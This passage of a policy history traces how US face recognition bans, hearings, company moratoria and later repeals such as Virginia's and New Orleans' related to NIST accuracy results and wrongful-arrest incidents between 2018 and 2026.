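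Amazon objected to the confidence threshold in the ACLU's test. Rekognition gives each pair of faces a confidence score and by default reports a match at 80% or above. Matt Wood of Amazon wrote that 80% suited many uses but was "not the right setting for public safety use cases", for which the company recommended 99% (post reproduced in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018). Amazon reported no false matches when it ran a similar search at 99% on a collection about 30 times as large (*Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*, Biometric Update).

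This is a fair technical point, but a stricter threshold also makes the software miss more wanted people, and a count of zero false matches does not measure how many it would miss at 99%.

On 27 July, the day Wood's post appeared, the ACLU (2018) replied that Amazon's own guide for police, written in June 2017 with the sheriff's office in Oregon, had used an 85% threshold. Garvie later told Congress that deputies from the same office had charged a man whom the software had scored at 70%, although it had scored somebody else at 90%. Nothing obliged police departments to follow Amazon's recommendations. The ACLU had a Stanford professor check its results, but it did not release the mugshots, to protect the people in them. This weakened its position, because nobody else could repeat exactly the same test.

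The test was extremely effective politically. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat and one of the 28, told colleagues in 2019 that he "was not even paying attention to this technology" until it misidentified him. After that, his office met Amazon's representatives nine times. Three of the 28 sat on the House Oversight Committee. The test harmed nobody, so it was not a public incident in the usual sense, but campaigners had created a substitute for one at very little cost, with a date, national coverage and victims whom every legislator knew.

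### San Francisco, 14 May 2019

In November 2018, four months after the ACLU's test, NIST reported its twentyfold fall in missed matches. Twenty-five privacy, civil rights and justice groups wrote to San Francisco's officials in April 2019 to support a proposed surveillance ordinance. The Board of Supervisors approved it by 8 votes to 1 in a first vote on 14 May. VentureBeat named the one opponent as Catherine Stefani, who said amendments had not met her concerns about public safety. A second reading was due on 21 May, and the ordinance's text records amendments from that day.

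Most of the ordinance adapts the ACLU's 2016 model. A department that wants a surveillance tool has to write an impact report and get the board to approve a policy for its use, and the city's controller audits the results every year. The ban is one subsection, which makes it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition or information from it. A department that receives such information by accident does not break the law if it did not ask for the information and logs it. The ban does not apply to federally regulated parts of the airport and port, or to private companies.

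The San Francisco Board of Supervisors wrote in its findings that face recognition's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". An aide to Aaron Peskin, the sponsor, told ABA Journal that his office had also weighed the software's documented errors on darker-skinned and female faces.

The police lost very little, as they had stopped testing face recognition in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. At the board meeting, their representative complained that complying with the legislation would take two to four extra employees, but this concern was about the paperwork for other surveillance tools rather than the loss of face recognition. After the vote, a police spokesman told MuckRock that the department was happy the supervisors had addressed some of its concerns (*With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in*).

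Some residents objected. Frank Noto, who ran a community group called Stop Crime SF, told ABA Journal that he would have supported a moratorium but thought a permanent ban was "stupid", because the software might one day find a kidnap victim or a lost person with dementia. Still, Mehrotra described local opposition as minimal. It helps explain this that no department was defending a system it relied on.

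### Congress, eight days later

Elijah Cummings, the Maryland Democrat who now chaired the House Oversight Committee, opened a hearing on face recognition on 22 May 2019. Committee staff briefed members on Georgetown's figures, Buolamwini's work, GAO's recommendations and San Francisco's ban (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Hearing on "Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)"*, 2019). People who had produced much of the evidence over the previous three years testified in person. The witnesses were Buolamwini, Garvie, Neema Singh Guliani of the ACLU, a law professor who favoured strict limits, and one former police leader.

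Even Cedric Alexander, a police veteran who opposed a moratorium, called San Francisco's ban "an understandable overreaction", given the lack of any law or agreed practice.

The transcript of the hearing also shows how much the two parties agreed. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, was alarmed that the FBI could search licence photographs from 18 states without approval from any elected official, and he called for a "time out". Mark Meadows, another Republican, told the Democrats that they had found "the sweet spot that brings progressives and conservatives together". Cummings expected to get legislation out.

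On 4 June the committee heard from the agencies. GAO's witness testified that the FBI had still not adequately addressed five of GAO's recommendations (House Oversight Committee, *Oversight Committee Held Bipartisan Hearing on Federal Agencies' Use of Facial Recognition*, 2019). At the end of the year EFF noted that the promised bill had "yet to materialize".

Congress had held three hearings in a little over two years, with support from both parties and no organised witness defending the status quo, but had enacted nothing. In San Francisco, one supervisor with a draft ordinance and six or seven willing colleagues was enough to pass a ban.

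### How the clause travelled

Somerville's council voted unanimously for its ban in late June 2019. The ordinance was not attached to a wider surveillance law, although the ACLU's *Somerville Becomes First East Coast City to Ban Government Use* presented it as part of the group's national campaign.

Oakland already had a surveillance ordinance, so the council only had to amend it to ban face recognition. Brian Hofer, who chaired the city's privacy commission, told The Daily Beast (*Facial Recognition Bans*) that he had copied and pasted the language of San Francisco's ban, which he had written with Peskin and the ACLU lawyer Matt Cagle. The ban took up five sentences in a 12-page law. Fewer than ten people spoke about it at the council meeting on 16 July, none of them against, and all eight councillors voted for it. A final vote was due on 17 September, and by October both Oakland and Berkeley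 had bans in force.

Oakland's police also said they did not use face recognition. They had asked for permission to run it on recorded footage, and the council refused.

The bans could spread quickly because thirteen cities and counties had by then adopted some version of the wider law, with its definitions and approval process, and each could add a ban with a short amendment. After Oakland's vote, councillors in Ithaca, New York, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, rang Oakland's council president to ask for the text. Cagle said that the ACLU was hearing from another interested legislator every few days.

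But a ready-made text was not enough to produce a ban. The first three cities to ban face recognition were not on the ACLU's 2016 launch list, and none of the 12 cities on that list had passed a ban by the end of July 2019. Nashville and Tallahassee had passed surveillance oversight laws without a ban. The Daily Beast pointed out that the three cities with bans were all strongly left-leaning.

The places that used face recognition most were not the first to ban it either. Detroit had a million-dollar system that could scan faces on live video, and New York's police credited face searches with 998 arrests in 2018. Hofer expected his hardest fights to be in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, where the sheriffs used the technology. The campaign won its first bans where it had allies on the council and the police had little to give up.

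### No wrongful arrest to point to

At the May hearing Carol Miller, a West Virginia Republican, asked Guliani and Garvie to discuss wrongful arrests caused by face recognition errors, but neither named a case. Guliani said there was no good data, because police did not report false matches and often did not tell defendants about the search. Garvie added that New York's police had made close to 3,000 arrests with the help of the software and had not told the vast majority of those defendants that they had used it. The committee staff's briefing did not list a wrongful arrest either.

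No American arrest caused by a mistaken police face search was widely known when San Francisco, Somerville and Oakland voted. The first to get wide publicity came to light in 2020. But Garvie's answer suggests that police secrecy, rather than good software, may explain why no earlier case was widely known.

Buolamwini came closest to naming a case. She said that police had falsely arrested an 18-year-old, a Mr Bah, several times after a system misidentified him as a thief in Apple's stores. He had sued Apple in April 2019. At that point his case was an allegation about a company's software, and the accounts of San Francisco's vote mention it only in passing.

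The campaigners had other events to cite:

- In 2015 police in Baltimore used face recognition to find and arrest people at the protests over Freddie Gray, who had died at the hands of the police. Cummings had marched in the city then and called the issue "very personal".
- In Florida, Willie Lynch was serving eight years for selling $50 worth of crack cocaine after police searched for him with a grainy phone photograph. His complaint was that prosecutors had withheld the software's other possible matches, and an appeal court rejected it in December 2018. Nobody had shown that he was innocent.
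- In spring 2019 the authorities in Sri Lanka wrongly named a Brown University student as a suspect in the Easter bombings. She received death threats, but nobody arrested her.
- Two days after San Francisco's vote, the Washington Post reported that some police forces ran searches with sketches and celebrity lookalikes. New York officers had used a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson to look for a beer thief.

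San Francisco's licence-plate case of 2014 belongs with these. Few of them involve the software picking the wrong face. In Baltimore the objection was that the software had worked, and in New York the officers had supplied the wrong picture.

Campaigners also relied heavily on events abroad. Cagle, explaining San Francisco's vote, pointed to China's use of face recognition "to track and control populations". Republicans on the House committee asked about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese government tracks with it. They could see in China what the technology could do at scale, which may have partly made up for the lack of a local victim.

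### Too inaccurate, or too accurate

The campaign complained both that the software was not good enough and that it might become too good. Buolamwini wanted a moratorium until there was scientific evidence that the software had "reached maturity". Hofer told Mehrotra that his biggest worry was "that it'll get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance". Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, told the House hearing that he worried about software that worked 100% of the time.

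The improvement in the software mattered to some of the people who wrote and supported the bans, even though none of the ordinances gave it as a reason. Ben Ewen-Campen, who introduced Somerville's ban, spoke of a feeling in 2019 that technological change was "inevitable" and privacy was losing. That feeling was a response to progress in general and would be hard to tie to any particular test result. Asked how fast face recognition was developing, Garvie said "incredibly fast", then warned that better algorithms would not help if police kept feeding them bad photographs.

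While face recognition software was improving but still visibly flawed, people worried about its improvement and people worried about its errors could support the same restriction. The wording of the restriction determined whether better accuracy could loosen it. San Francisco's ban has no accuracy test, so it applies however accurate the software becomes. The bill that the ACLU supported in Massachusetts was a moratorium, under which the state could permit face recognition only by passing a later law that set minimum accuracy rates. Those rates would have worked much like a capability threshold, except that reaching them would have allowed police use instead of triggering restrictions.

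## Wrongful arrests, protests and company moratoria, late 2019 to 2020

Campaigners won the first bans without a well-known American wrongful arrest to cite. The first such case became widely known in June 2020, a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and set off protests across the country. Also in June, three large technology companies stopped or paused sales of face recognition to police, and Boston's council voted to ban the city government from using it. This period looks more like incidents driving policy than any other in the record, so it is worth checking when work on each action began.

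| Date | Event | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2019 | NIST publishes a study of errors by race, sex and age | Yes, NIST had reported such gaps for one-to-one software since 2017 |
| 15 January 2020 | House Oversight Committee hearing | Yes, the third since May 2019 |
| 18 January | The New York Times exposes Clearview AI | News report |
| 24 January | New Jersey halts police use of Clearview | No |
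| 25 May | Murder of George Floyd | Incident |
| 8–11 June | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limit sales to police | Partly, campaigners had pressed Amazon for two years |
| 24 June | Boston City Council passes a ban | Yes, introduced on 6 May |
| 24 June | First reports of Robert Williams's wrongful arrest | Incident, from January |
| 9 September | Portland, Oregon, passes a ban | Yes, under discussion since 2019 |
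| 29 September | Detroit renews its software contract | Yes, proposed in June |

### What NIST measured

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) lists the 2016 Georgetown report among the reasons for the study. The researchers ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race recorded, so for the other photographs they compared people by country of birth, across 24 countries.

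They used the same threshold for everyone, as real systems do. Most academic studies had compared miss rates at a set false match rate, which hides any difference in false matches between groups. If a border gate wrongly accepts one in 100,000 pairs of strangers from one country, and false matches are 100 times as common among people from another, the gate wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs from the second country.

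NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. In one-to-one matching of the immigration photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter, though NIST did not test for causes. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and Black and Asian people also had raised rates. Black people had the lowest miss rates in the mugshots, possibly because less time had passed between their photographs.

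Much of the coverage reduced the evidence on misidentification to one number. Michigan Public's *Detroit City Council passes police facial recognition contract* (2020), for example, reported that Black faces were up to 100 times as likely as white faces to be misidentified. The clearest hundredfold gap was between people born in different countries, and it came from one-to-one matching, which compares two photos, whereas detectives search a database.

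The gaps usually persisted in database searches too, but Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false matches for some developers' search software, including Idemia's and an NEC algorithm that was on many measures the most accurate they had tested. The industry used this finding in its defense. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, cited "The Critics Were Wrong" by Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro, which argued that the best algorithms were neither racist nor sexist.

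The reply is right about the best software, which weakens the claim that bias is built into the technology. But police didn't have to buy the best software or replace old versions, so the reply is little evidence of what they had bought. It also doesn't account for how detectives search. Grother and colleagues call differences in the software's false match rates "immaterial" for searches with no threshold. The outcome of those searches depends on the person who reads the list of possible matches, and the study did not test people.

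Grother and colleagues also noted that nobody had ever formally specified how large a gap between groups was tolerable in any use of biometrics, so there was no capability threshold for the results of this study, or of NIST's earlier ones, to cross.

### The third House hearing

Charles Romine of NIST presented these results to Congress four weeks later. In the transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020), Carolyn Maloney, the New York Democrat who became chair after Elijah Cummings died, said it was the committee's third hearing on the subject in that Congress. The study gave members new figures, but it can't have prompted the hearings, which had begun seven months earlier.

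Maloney said the technology was "just not ready for primetime" and promised a bill "in the very near future". Jim Jordan, the senior Republican, said his side was working on one too. Jimmy Gomez, one of the members the ACLU's test had misidentified, conceded that the issue probably didn't rank in any American's top three.

Mark Meadows thought his colleagues were wrong to focus on false matches, which he expected to disappear "within months". He was more afraid that the software would identify Gomez correctly and that someone would misuse the result. He asked whether an accuracy standard set by Congress should be 100% or 95%. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, held much the same view from the left, warning that narrow accuracy standards could "mask harm". Castro, who also testified, wanted federal accuracy standards for government purchases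 and no bans.

Like Franken in 2012, Meadows treated the software's progress as a reason to act early. His forecast about errors was far too optimistic, but his argument did not depend on the date. Congress still passed no law on the subject.

Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams on 9 January, six days before the hearing, after a false match. His case did not become public until June, so it could not have influenced anyone in Washington that winter.

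### Clearview AI

Three days after the hearing, Hill (2020) reported in the New York Times article *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* that Clearview, a small company, had copied more than three billion images from the public internet into a database. The database held about a hundred times as many photographs as the FBI's system had in 2016. A user could upload a picture of a stranger and get back a likely identity within seconds. According to The Hill's *Democratic senator presses facial recognition company after reports of law enforcement collaboration*, more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started working with Clearview in the previous year.

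Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent Clearview questions on 23 January, five days after the article. *Will Others Follow NJ's Lead In Banning Facial Recognition App?* (Karp, 2020) reported that New Jersey's attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, told county prosecutors the next day to stop using the app. On 10 March Vermont sued Clearview, accusing it of collecting images of residents' faces without consent and of breaking a new state law on data brokers (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 2020). The office noted that no police force in Vermont had used the app.

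This is the strongest evidence for the incident explanation in the whole period. New Jersey's order named one product, came within a week of one article and had no visible drafting history. It was also narrow and presented as temporary, and it could be made quickly because it needed no vote. In Biometric Update's *New Jersey law enforcement blocked from using facial recognition tech*, the attorney general's spokeswoman described it as a request to stop "until we get a better handle on the situation". Vermont relied on existing law, as did the ACLU when it sued Clearview in Illinois.

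Hill's exposé of Clearview is harder to classify because there was no single victim and the shock came from what the app could do. Clearview's advance was having more photographs rather than a lower error rate, so NIST's tables would not have shown it. As at the 2012 Senate hearing, a demonstration of what software could do to an ordinary person drew more official attention than a published accuracy figure.

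### How a police killing reached face recognition

George Floyd died after a police officer knelt on his neck for several minutes while he pleaded for air. Software played no part in his death, but within about two weeks face recognition had become part of the national argument about policing.

The protests were one reason, because police could identify people in the large crowds from photographs. On 8 June Markey (2020) wrote to Clearview again, about reports that police in cities with protests might be using its app. Baltimore's police had already used face recognition at the Freddie Gray protests five years earlier.

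The killing also led congressional Democrats to introduce the Justice in Policing Act on 8 June. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the bill would have limited federal agents' use of face recognition and banned its use with body cameras. Three earlier hearings had not led to a standalone law restricting face recognition, but restrictions could now be part of a police reform package. The House passed the package on 25 June, but the Senate never did.

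Campaigners had presented face recognition as a problem of racial bias since *Gender Shades* in 2018, so companies and councils that wanted to show they were acting on racism in policing had a proposal ready to adopt. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window opened for one problem, and people with a solution to a related problem used it to promote theirs. If Floyd had been killed in 2015, before the campaign began, face recognition would probably have received little attention.

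### What the companies actually stopped

IBM acted first, on 8 June. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five sponsors of the policing bill, according to News India Times' *CEO of IBM Arvind Krishna tells Congress*. The letter named George Floyd and announced that IBM had withdrawn its general-purpose face recognition and analysis software. IBM would still support existing customers, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

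Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. It exempted organisations that use the software to find trafficking victims and missing children. The statement did not mention Floyd. Amazon said Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge" and that it hoped a year would give lawmakers time to write rules.

Microsoft followed on 11 June. Its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell face recognition to US police until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reported that the company supplied no US police department at the time, so it was giving up no current business. Smith described the decision as in keeping with past policy. According to FedScoop, he gave no firm answer when Politico asked about federal law enforcement.

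These announcements restricted police very little. The New York Times' *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) called them "largely symbolic", because police mostly bought from less famous suppliers such as NEC, Rank One Computing and Clearview. They were not public policy, so they count neither as policy attention nor as enactment. Amazon's pause lasted longer than the company first promised. Amazon extended it indefinitely on 18 May 2021, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021). Microsoft's condition was still unmet then, as Congress had passed no national law.

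The incident explanation fits the timing well. Three companies acted within four days, and IBM mentioned George Floyd's killing. Amazon had resisted the ACLU and its allies for two years, then gave way 16 days after Floyd's death. But their campaign mattered too. Amazon's shareholders voted on proposals about Rekognition on 27 May, two days after the killing, and such proposals take months to reach a ballot. The protests probably determined when Amazon acted, though the demands people were making of it came from the earlier campaign.

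### Boston

Boston's face recognition ban at first seems the clearest product of that summer. The council approved it unanimously on 24 June, a month after Floyd's death, and Ricardo Arroyo, one of its two sponsors, linked it to "marches and protests for rights", Fox News reported. Connecticut Public (2020) described Boston as the second-largest community in the world to adopt such a ban.

But Arroyo and Michelle Wu had introduced the ordinance on 6 May, 19 days before George Floyd's killing. The text gives three reasons for the ban: governments' use of surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic, the software's lower accuracy on African American and Asian American faces, and the bans that other Massachusetts towns had passed. The council's committee amended the ordinance after the protests began, but none of the changes listed in Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020) altered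 those reasons. The ordinance that passed does not mention Floyd, police violence or the protests.

The ACLU of Massachusetts had been running a campaign called Press Pause on Face Surveillance since June 2019. Five places in the state, Springfield, Cambridge, Northampton, Brookline and Somerville, had passed bans in its first eight months. The move in Boston came in May because the police contract for BriefCam, a program for sorting through video, was due to expire on the 14th. The police's version could not recognise faces but the latest one could, so a routine renewal might have given the city a face surveillance network without a vote.

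The protests may still have affected the ordinance's speed and content. The committee held its hearing on 9 June and a working session on 19 June, and the ordinance passed seven weeks after it was introduced, during a pandemic. Amendments also made it tougher. They let people who win a lawsuit under the ordinance recover legal fees, extended the ban to private surveillance carried out under a city permit, and barred officials from using face recognition evidence that they had asked someone else to generate. Some of the new language came from Arroyo and EFF. Councillors were plausibly readier to accept it that month, but there is no way to know what they would have accepted otherwise. The unanimous vote is weak evidence of the protests' influence, because Somerville and Oakland had voted unanimously the year before without any protests.

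The committee heard that Boston's police did not use face recognition because it was unreliable. At the working session, police representatives asked only for wording that would let them keep using BriefCam to recognise objects, with its face features switched off. Poor accuracy helped Boston's ban indirectly, by leaving the police with no reason to fight it.

### Portland

On 9 September, Portland's council barred city departments from using face recognition. A separate ordinance barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public, starting in January 2021. No other American city had extended a ban to shops and hotels.

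By then Portland had seen more than three months of nearly continuous protests, which may well have helped the ordinance pass, as in Boston. But the city's commissioners had been discussing a ban since 2019, and before the end of that year their discussions already included covering private businesses. The protests therefore can't explain that coverage, which is the ordinance's most unusual feature.

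### Robert Williams and Detroit

The New York Times reported Williams's arrest on the day Boston voted on its ban. The ACLU's *Man Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart* called the arrest the first known case of its kind in the United States. Boston's councillors had settled the text of the ban days earlier, so the arrest cannot have caused it.

The case began in October 2018, when someone stole five watches worth $3,800 from a Detroit shop. In March 2019 a Michigan State Police examiner used a blurry still from the shop's video to search 49 million photographs. The software returned a list of likely faces that included Williams's driving licence picture. The examiner sent the picture to Detroit's police in a report with a warning in bold capitals that it was not a positive identification and not grounds for arrest.

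Detectives then put the photograph in a six-picture lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft. She picked Williams. Police handcuffed him on his front lawn in front of his wife and daughters and held him for 30 hours. Williams recalls that when he held the still up beside his face, one detective told the other that "the computer got it wrong". Nobody had checked where he was at the time of the theft. He had been driving home from work and had posted a video to Instagram on the way.

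Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later but could still bring it back. They apologised only after the Times article appeared.

Michigan's system used components from NEC and Rank One. NEC also made the algorithm that had done so well in NIST's study, though Michigan was not necessarily running that version. The supplier, DataWorks Plus, told the Times that it did not formally measure its systems' accuracy or bias. A better algorithm might have kept Williams off the list, but a detective might also have prevented the arrest by asking him where he had been that evening, which was already possible in 2019.

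Detroit had argued about face recognition for months before its police arrested Robert Williams. In September 2019 the city's Board of Police Commissioners voted 8–3 to limit searches to still images of people suspected of violent crimes or home invasion, and to forbid scanning live video (Michigan Public's *Detroit police commissioners approve facial recognition policy* (2019)). The policy would have ruled out a search in his shoplifting case, but the police had run it six months before the vote, and apparently nobody withdrew old leads afterwards. In 2024 the department told WXYZ, a local television station, that it had created a specific face recognition policy "following the incident". Unless it meant a later revision, this is wrong, because the board approved its policy before the arrest.

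Detroit extended its face recognition contract after wrongful arrests there became public, which is evidence against the idea that incidents drive policy where they happen. The police had proposed the extension in June 2020, but withdrew it when the first wrongful arrest was reported and brought it back three months later, after the outcry had faded (Ikonomova, 2020, *Detroit facial recognition here to stay; City Council votes to extend contract*). By then a second Black man, Michael Oliver, had also come forward about a false arrest and sued. About 30 people spoke against the contract, and protesters drove in a caravan to one councillor's house. On 29 September the council approved it by 6 votes to 3, at $220,000 for two years.

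The police chief, James Craig, had conceded that 96% of the system's potential matches were wrong, but argued that human checks prevented false arrests. Officials credited the technology with helping in at least 56 arrests since 2017, including some of murder suspects. James Tate, who voted for the contract, said that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools". Police and city officials told the council that they would keep using the software even if members rejected the contract. Tawana Petty, an activist, told the council that predominantly white cities were banning the technology while Detroit used it on Black residents.

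Boston passed a ban on face recognition with no local victim, while Detroit kept the software despite two local victims, national coverage and organised opposition. The most notable difference is that Detroit's police were using it, could name cases it had helped to solve, and had allies on the council who feared crime. Crime rates and local politics also differed, so two cities cannot establish the cause. But the comparison fits the first bans, which also passed where a ban would take little away from police.

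Williams's arrest eventually changed Detroit's rules through a lawsuit, which the city settled on 28 June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and agreed to change how its police use face recognition (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). Officers may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one, which is how they came to arrest Williams. The settlement also requires police to audit every case from 2017 to 2023 in which they used the technology to get an arrest warrant, and to tell a prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence. Detroit police had made several more false arrests involving face recognition before the settlement, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

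## Repeals, new limits and better algorithms, 2021 to 2026

In February 2021, nine months after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, the city council voted 13–0 to ban the city's use of face recognition. The Tenth Amendment Center (2021), a partner in the ACLU's 2016 campaign, reported that the ordinance also bars the police from using information the software produces or buying searches from firms such as Clearview AI. Munira Mohamed of the ACLU of Minnesota, who led the coalition behind the ban, argued in a statement that residents should choose what surveillance equipment their police use, which was the idea behind the ACLU's 2016 model bill. Her statement did not mention the software's error rates.

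After that the spread of bans slowed. EFF counted 17 communities with bans three years after San Francisco's vote. The campaign group Fight for the Future counted Vermont and 21 local governments in March 2023, including places that had since relaxed their bans. In spring 2026 the ACLU's Yu and Wessler put the number at "more than 20" in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. The groups count differently, but the total can't have grown much after 2022. Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* suggested in May 2022 that the bans might already have peaked.

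### How much better the software became

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) searched a database of 12 million mugshots without setting a minimum similarity score for matches. The best algorithm failed to rank the right face first in about one search in 1,000. In 2018, Microsoft's algorithm had failed in four or five searches in 1,000 on a database of that size.

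With the threshold set so that only one search in 1,000 raised a false alarm, the two best algorithms, from SenseTime and NEC, missed between 3% and 5% of the people they should have found. SIAT's algorithm had missed 10.7% at that setting in 2018. Part of the improvement came from NIST removing stray pictures, such as tattoos of faces and faces printed on T-shirts, from the test set.

Progress at strict thresholds is harder because the remaining false alarms come from people who really look alike. In the 2021 results, misses rose steeply once the operator allowed fewer than about one false alarm in 400 searches. At those thresholds, twins, lookalikes and people registered twice under different names scored as high as true matches.

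Poor photographs remained a problem too. Grother and colleagues tested algorithms on pictures from kiosks resembling cash machines. These pictures often cut off part of the face or showed people looking down, and even the more accurate algorithms often failed to identify the person in more than 20% of them.

Later results are better still. Slides by Grother compare algorithms on two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 could not match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gave miss rates of 0.10% to 0.15% for leading developers at one false alarm per 1,000 searches, which would be at least a twentyfold fall in three years. If the setting allowed slightly more false alarms than that, much of the fall would disappear, because miss rates begin to change steeply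 close to this setting. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August 2026 that it had come first in most scenarios of NIST's latest database-search test.

The gaps between demographic groups have also narrowed and are now very small, at least among the top-ranked algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. So by the mid-2020s, campaigners could no longer argue that the best software was too inaccurate or too biased for police to use on good photographs.

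### Virginia bans the software, then allows it

Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?* reports that Lashrecse Aird, a state delegate, wrote the bill behind Virginia's 2021 restriction after news broke that Norfolk police had been using face recognition without the knowledge of the mayor and most councillors. Ryan McDougle, a state senator, made the bill stricter because he was worried about false matches and wanted to give legislators time to write something more detailed.

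The governor approved the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 537* (2021) on 7 April. It barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition software unless another statute expressly allowed it. The state police were exempt and could still run searches for local departments.

A year later the legislature replaced the ban. Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* reported that both parties supported the change and saw the 2021 law as temporary. Delegate James Leftwich called the law a "timeout". Scott Surovell, the senator who sponsored the replacement, said that legislators had not properly discussed McDougle's amendments. The limits had also surprised some local police who were used to the software.

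Surovell said many of the mistaken arrests had involved older versions of the technology and errors by police, and he compared the public's unease to the first reactions to police radar. Better software gave a legislator a reason to loosen a rule, which is one of the effects the capability explanation allows for.

### What the 98% rule required

The replacement let police use software that met a capability threshold. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *VA SB741* (2022), the state could approve only software that NIST had tested and that had scored at least 98% true positives, meaning it found the right person in at least 98 of every 100 searches for people in the database. Virginia was the first state to require a NIST evaluation for police software, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022).

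Summaries of Virginia's law made its accuracy rule sound stricter than it was. *Governing* described the rule as requiring 98% accuracy across races and genders, and the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) gave a similar account. The statute, printed in the Code of Virginia as *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, required 98% accuracy only "within one or more datasets relevant to the application". Differences between demographic groups had to be "minimal", but the statute set no numerical limit.

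The rule also set no false match rate, and a miss rate means little without one. Applying the rule to NIST's published results shows how much this omission matters.

| NIST result | True positives | Reaches 98%? |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2013–14, 1.6 million people, no threshold | 95.9% | No |
| Best of 2018, 1.6 million people, no threshold | 99.77% | Yes |
| Best of 2018, 1.6 million people, one false alarm per 1,000 searches | 98.4% | Yes |
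| Two best of early 2021, 12 million people, one false alarm per 1,000 searches | 95–97% | No |
| More accurate algorithms of early 2021, kiosk photographs | Often below 80% | No |

A vendor needed only one relevant set of test results, so a product could pass on mugshots with no threshold even if it failed on the pictures that detectives more often have. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* warned that relying on a single set of results could endanger people of colour. The law also did not cap false matches, the error that leads police to innocent people.

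Other parts of the law probably protected people better. Police could search only for listed purposes and could not track an identified person in public in real time. They could not use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, but a defendant could use the match as evidence of innocence. An operator who broke the rules committed a crime.

Hardly anyone seems to have used the permission. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported a search in 2023 or 2024. The state police had software from DataWorks Plus, which also supplied the system that misidentified Robert Williams in Michigan, but they reported no searches and gave up the software in March 2024.

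The department then surveyed 199 local and campus forces and analysed 154 replies. Only three forces said they had used face recognition. Two had not disclosed this because they wanted to protect current investigations, and the third did not know that it had to report. Of the forces that had never considered the software, 67 said they lacked the money, 57 said they had not thought of it, and only eight cited the state's policy or reporting rules. These answers may be unreliable, since the forces were reporting on themselves and Norfolk's police, in the same state, had once used the software without telling most of the council. If the answers are roughly right, legislators overturned the ban to benefit police forces that mostly did not want the software enough to pay for it.

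### Crime in New Orleans

New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020. In 2022 the city replaced the ban with a set of conditions, and officials cited a rise in violent crime as the reason. Mayor LaToya Cantrell called the software a "valuable, force-multiplying tool", and the police chief also argued for it. Two councillors, Lesli Harris and JP Morrell, opposed the change because they feared the list of permitted uses would grow.

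Police could already request a face recognition search for any of 47 "significant" crimes, including murder, rape and purse snatching. A state intelligence centre ran the search, and officers could treat the result only as a lead. The city had considered requiring a judge's approval first, but the judges refused because they didn't understand the technology well enough.

The early results do not show much benefit to police. A police spokesperson told Government Technology that the department had received approval for ten searches since the change. Four returned possible matches, and in two cases police arrested someone or obtained a warrant. In both of those cases, police said the identification came from further investigation or from a separate inquiry into a related crime. Investigators caught one false match before anyone acted on it.

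In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras, outside the search procedure the city had approved. The department had paused the alerts in April.

The same shift was under way elsewhere in 2022. Biometric Update reported that Cleveland, Akron and Canton in Ohio had spent pandemic relief money on surveillance that included face recognition. In Long Beach, California, the news site Knock LA found that police had run more than 4,000 searches between 2009 and 2020, and that most of those described involved people at lawful protests against police brutality. Campaigners had warned of exactly this abuse. The city's technology commission, which can only make recommendations, asked for a moratorium, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United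 States*.

### Laws with an end date

In 2019 California barred police from using face recognition with body cameras. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Phil Ting, feared constant mass surveillance and wrongful arrests. The ACLU had repeated its Congress experiment with the state's legislators, and the software falsely matched 26 of them with arrest photographs.

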